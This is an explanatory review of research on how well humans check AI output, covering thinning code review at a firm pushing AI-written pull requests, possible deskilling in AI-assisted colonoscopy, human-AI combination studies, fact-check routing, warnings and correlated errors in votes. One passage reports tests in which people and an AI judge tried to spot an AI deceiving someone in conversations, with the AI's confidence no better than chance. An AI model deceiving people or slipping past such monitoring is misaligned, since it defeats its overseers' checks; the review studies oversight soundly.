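*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are accepted. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

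The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose only from 39 to about 65.

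The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of attention to give, but an approval without comment doesn't prove careless reading, since a good change may need none. AI-written changes got at least as much attention as other changes by the same author in the same month, drawing about 9% more human comments and taking about 20% longer from first review to acceptance.

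Other data suggest that people review code less often mainly where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so not all of the difference from other developers is due to AI.

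In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Survey respondents who used AI to help with reviewing did not find it any easier to keep up.

### Whether reverts would reveal the missed errors

He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect them to rise if thinner human review let more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

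This is decent evidence that the code did not suddenly become much worse, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It is weaker evidence that reviewers missed no more errors than before. Somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Roughly speaking,

share of changes reverted = share that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone reverts

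Developers would revert 2% of all accepted changes if 4% were faulty and they reverted half of those, or if 8% were faulty and they reverted a quarter. The share of faulty changes that developers reverted could well have fallen at this company, because fewer people read the code and could notice a fault, and AI made it easier to write a repair instead of reverting the change. Reverts also come later than the changes they undo, so their share looks smaller while the total number of changes is growing.

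Some faults would rarely lead to a revert. A security hole can sit unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain causes trouble only when someone tries to change it. He and colleagues say their measures miss such defects. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired new AI-written bugs or old human-written ones, but the researchers lacked the data to tell which.

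The flat figures may equally mean that nothing was lost. AI tools reviewed 84% of the changes by the end, and they may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. To find out, the company could plant bugs in some changes before review, or have experienced developers carefully recheck a random sample of approved changes.

### Losing the skill to check

Rechecking works only if the checkers can still recognise errors without the AI's help. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies that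 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), the HMP Global Learning Network reports. In an analysis that also adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower after doctors began using AI. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI probably contributed to the drop.

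The main objection is that the study compares two periods and has no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone was the cause. For example, the later patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been busier. Measuring similar centres without AI over the same months would have shown whether detection fell there too. The study by He and colleagues had such a comparison for output, because some developers at the company never adopted the tools.

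The detection rate doesn't measure how often doctors caught an adenoma that was there, because nobody knows how many patients in each period had one. A lower rate could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them. Adjusting for age and sex makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have picked up a bad habit rather than lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark suspicious spots, and searched less actively when it was off. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. A habit like that might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, while lost skill would take retraining to recover. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which it was.

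The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. The two are probably related, since a doctor who wouldn't have found a growth unaided is less likely to notice that the AI has missed it. The colonoscopy result is a reason to regularly test the unaided skill of people who judge AI-written arguments, proofs or code, but it isn't evidence that their skill has already declined.

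## Which forms of help make human checkers more accurate

A company that wants its human judges to catch more errors can give them evidence, such as web pages relevant to a claim, or add opinions from an AI or more people. It can also warn them that an output may be wrong, or give them only the cases where people are likely to do better than a machine.

People can judge more accurately with help and still score below the AI alone, so many studies also compare assisted judges with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever scores higher.

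### Why combinations often do worse than the better party

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cited. It reports differences in standard deviations to combine tests with different scales. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

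Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the pattern. The AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mistaken one species for another, but a person who does little better than guessing on hotel reviews has no good basis for overruling it.

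The same team repeated the analysis with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, and the team checked small samples of their work. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

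Most of the older experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went. When the AI explained itself but people got no such feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero, and none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback. Overseers seldom learn which of their verdicts were wrong, but an employer could mix in outputs with known answers and reveal those answers afterwards.

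### Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a division of work on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. The question was whether each sentence was factually accurate. The division worked as follows:

1. An AI checker split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.
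2. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict.
3. The share of the remaining attempts that gave this verdict became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts said "accurate", the confidence was 61%.
4. Above 62% confidence, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise several people judged the sentence, and their majority verdict replaced the AI's.

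This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single raters | 75.1% | not given |
| Majority of several raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI checker, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI checker, with people who saw evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

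(An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority of raters on all sentences, which is still below the AI.)

People found the 280 sentences harder than the rest, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. The gain from dividing the work is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

That is about 30 sentences. The AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638, so giving those to people would have lowered accuracy.

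The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. The reference answers were also human verdicts, each the majority of three raters trained in fact-checking. The researchers screened the participants, who were online workers, for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

Errors in the reference answers could matter, because the people's lead over the AI was only 30 sentences. If the trained raters and the online workers had made the same mistake on 15 of the 280 sentences, and the AI had been right, correcting those answers would take 15 points from the people and give 15 to the AI, which would erase the lead. Correcting mistakes that the trained raters shared only with the AI would widen the lead. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the reference answers by hand and found them very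 accurate, but trained raters are most likely to make mistakes on the hardest sentences.

### Evidence against verdicts

To find out what to show people, the researchers ran ten versions of the task at about the same time, each with its own group of roughly 72 raters. One group got no help. The others saw different parts of the AI checker's work. On the 280 sentences, individual raters scored as follows:

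| What raters saw | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the verdict was right, but reduced their accuracy about as much when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this over-reliance. Even a verdict and confidence score without reasoning made people significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong.

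Quotations alone were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A plausible reason is that the AI often finds a useful page even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the quotations still has to decide what they imply.

The best form of help depends on which cases people check. If the rates in the table also held for the sentences on which the AI was confident, where it was 92% accurate, raters would score about 83% with the verdict and 78% with quotations alone. A developer who tested both on those sentences would pick the verdict, although raters would do worse than the AI alone with either form of help.

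Another group saw two versions of the AI's work, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they scored 64.9%, no better than people without help. Debate had worked better in the experiments with hidden stories, where the advisers could show judges text the judges couldn't otherwise see. Here the raters could search the web themselves, and they had twice as much to read as any other group. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

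Further groups of raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. This incentive didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, and those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI.

### Help that stopped working

When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided individuals' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences. Showing raters quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who got every form of help, including the AI's verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on the 280 sentences, significantly worse than raters who got no help.

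Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to the raters' practice on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Less able raters may also have dropped out. Either way, the AI's work had not changed, and a better rater can gain less from a correct verdict and lose more from a wrong one.

Practice may also have raised the 91.3% result. That figure came from an extra round open to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. In the later study, dividing the work between the AI and practised raters who had no assistance gave 90.3%, and adding quotations gave 90.5%. Practice may therefore account for half or more of the two-point gain that seems, from the headline figures, to come from evidence. The six-point benefit of quotations in the table above is more reliable, because those groups worked at about the same time.

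### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

This arrangement suits factual claims because a layperson with a search engine can check many of them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on a wider range of material, including graduate-level science, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They used GPT-5-mini as the AI judge and more than 420 laypeople as the human judges. They set the cutoffs on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which avoids one weakness of the DeepMind study.

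On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of human judges scored 49.9%. The best division of work between them scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. A study this size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for assigning cases could not have raised accuracy more than 8.9 percentage points above the AI's own. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the three sets about deception, it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. This is unfortunate because people and the AI seemed to notice different things in those sets. In one, people recognised attempts at social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats.

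The DeepMind result did roughly hold on the most similar task, a set of factual questions that require web searches. Dividing the work raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that DeepMind found, but on 180 questions that is only three more correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The improvement came mostly from people adopting the AI's correct answers, and they tended to favour its first suggestion even when the second was correct.

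In the other form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the long stories, but on the deception tasks none of the final answers were right. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI produced questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These figures come from at most a few dozen questions per task, but the failure is easy to understand, because the AI divided up the work and so decided what people would look at.

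### Warnings, and what happens when they are wrong

All the assisted raters in the DeepMind study read several warnings that the AI's work could be misleading, and many over-relied on it anyway. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested warnings directly with 400 online workers, who answered questions, saw GPT-4o's advice and could then change their answers. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. On logic questions where people had first disagreed with the advice, they responded like this:

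| Warning | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 44% |
| A fixed reminder to verify the answer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting on words the AI was unsure of | 52% | 62% |

The fixed reminder improved people's choices, while highlighting seems to have made them more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong (the drop from 66% to 52% could be due to chance). When people estimated quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture, no warning reliably improved how well they used the advice. Each person answered only four questions. According to the paper, people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

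A warning that appears only on doubtful cases should be harder to ignore. Low confidence from the AI could trigger it, but then no warning would appear when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a second model to measure how unlikely the first model's answer is, and sending the most unlikely answers to people for review.

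A signal like this can be wrong in two ways. If it flags good advice, the judge may reject it, and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the flags. If it stays silent on bad advice, the judge may take the silence as reassurance. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a judge without any signal catches 10 of those errors. With the signal, the judge looks harder at flagged cases and relaxes on the rest, and so catches 70% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the others:

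| Errors flagged, out of 20 | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8 |

With these numbers, a signal that flags fewer than 60% of the errors does more harm than good, even though the judge gets better at the flagged cases. Real signals may not reach 60%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviews of AI-written code and analysis, and even the combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, according to an automatic count.

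Planted errors probably also make this kind of signal look better than it would be in practice. If researchers write a wrong diagnosis into ChatGPT's advice, other models given the same case are not especially likely to make that mistake. They are more likely to share ChatGPT's natural mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A signal built from other models is therefore most likely to miss the errors the models share, and a test with planted errors is a poor guide to how well it catches those.

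### Why majority votes need independent errors

Shared mistakes also limit how much a company gains by adding judges. If five judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, because three of them seldom make a mistake on the same item. The DeepMind study had about five raters per sentence, with individual accuracy of about 75%, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time.

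The likely reason is that some sentences mislead nearly everyone. Suppose that 80% of sentences are ordinary and each judge gets them right 90% of the time, while the other 20% are misleading and each judge gets them right 15% of the time. A single judge would be right 75% of the time overall. Five judges voting would get 99% of the ordinary sentences right but only 3% of the misleading ones, for a total of 80%. A thousand judges would also score 80%, because adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win on misleading sentences. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

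The same paper gives a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth. If there are n judges and the average correlation between their errors is γ, the effective number is

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

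Voting can be less accurate than a single good judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled human readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than the average reader, but less accurate than the best reader when some members of the group were much weaker than others.

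People and AI may gain more from voting together, because their errors tend to differ. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Nobody has to see the AI's answer first, so people can form their own view without having to resist its advice. On six existing sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos, this method was up to 10 points more accurate than a vote among three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

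Beating the AI is harder than beating other people. Under this rule, the AI's verdict loses only when both people reject it. If each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all their errors are unrelated, the arrangement beats the AI alone only when

[h / (1 − h)]² > a / (1 − a)

People who are right 75% of the time have 3 to 1 odds of being right. They can improve on an AI whose odds are up to the square of theirs, 9 to 1, which is 90% accuracy. People who are right 90% of the time can improve on an AI that is almost 99% accurate. Both limits are lower when people and the AI tend to make the same errors.

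*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that people who consult the same AI before they vote may share its errors. Showing people only evidence, without the AI's verdict, may reduce this risk. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI's quotations were individually right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority was right on 84.5%, so voting still corrected many of their mistakes. If all five voters on a sentence had seen the AI's verdict and copied it, voting could not have corrected the AI's mistakes.
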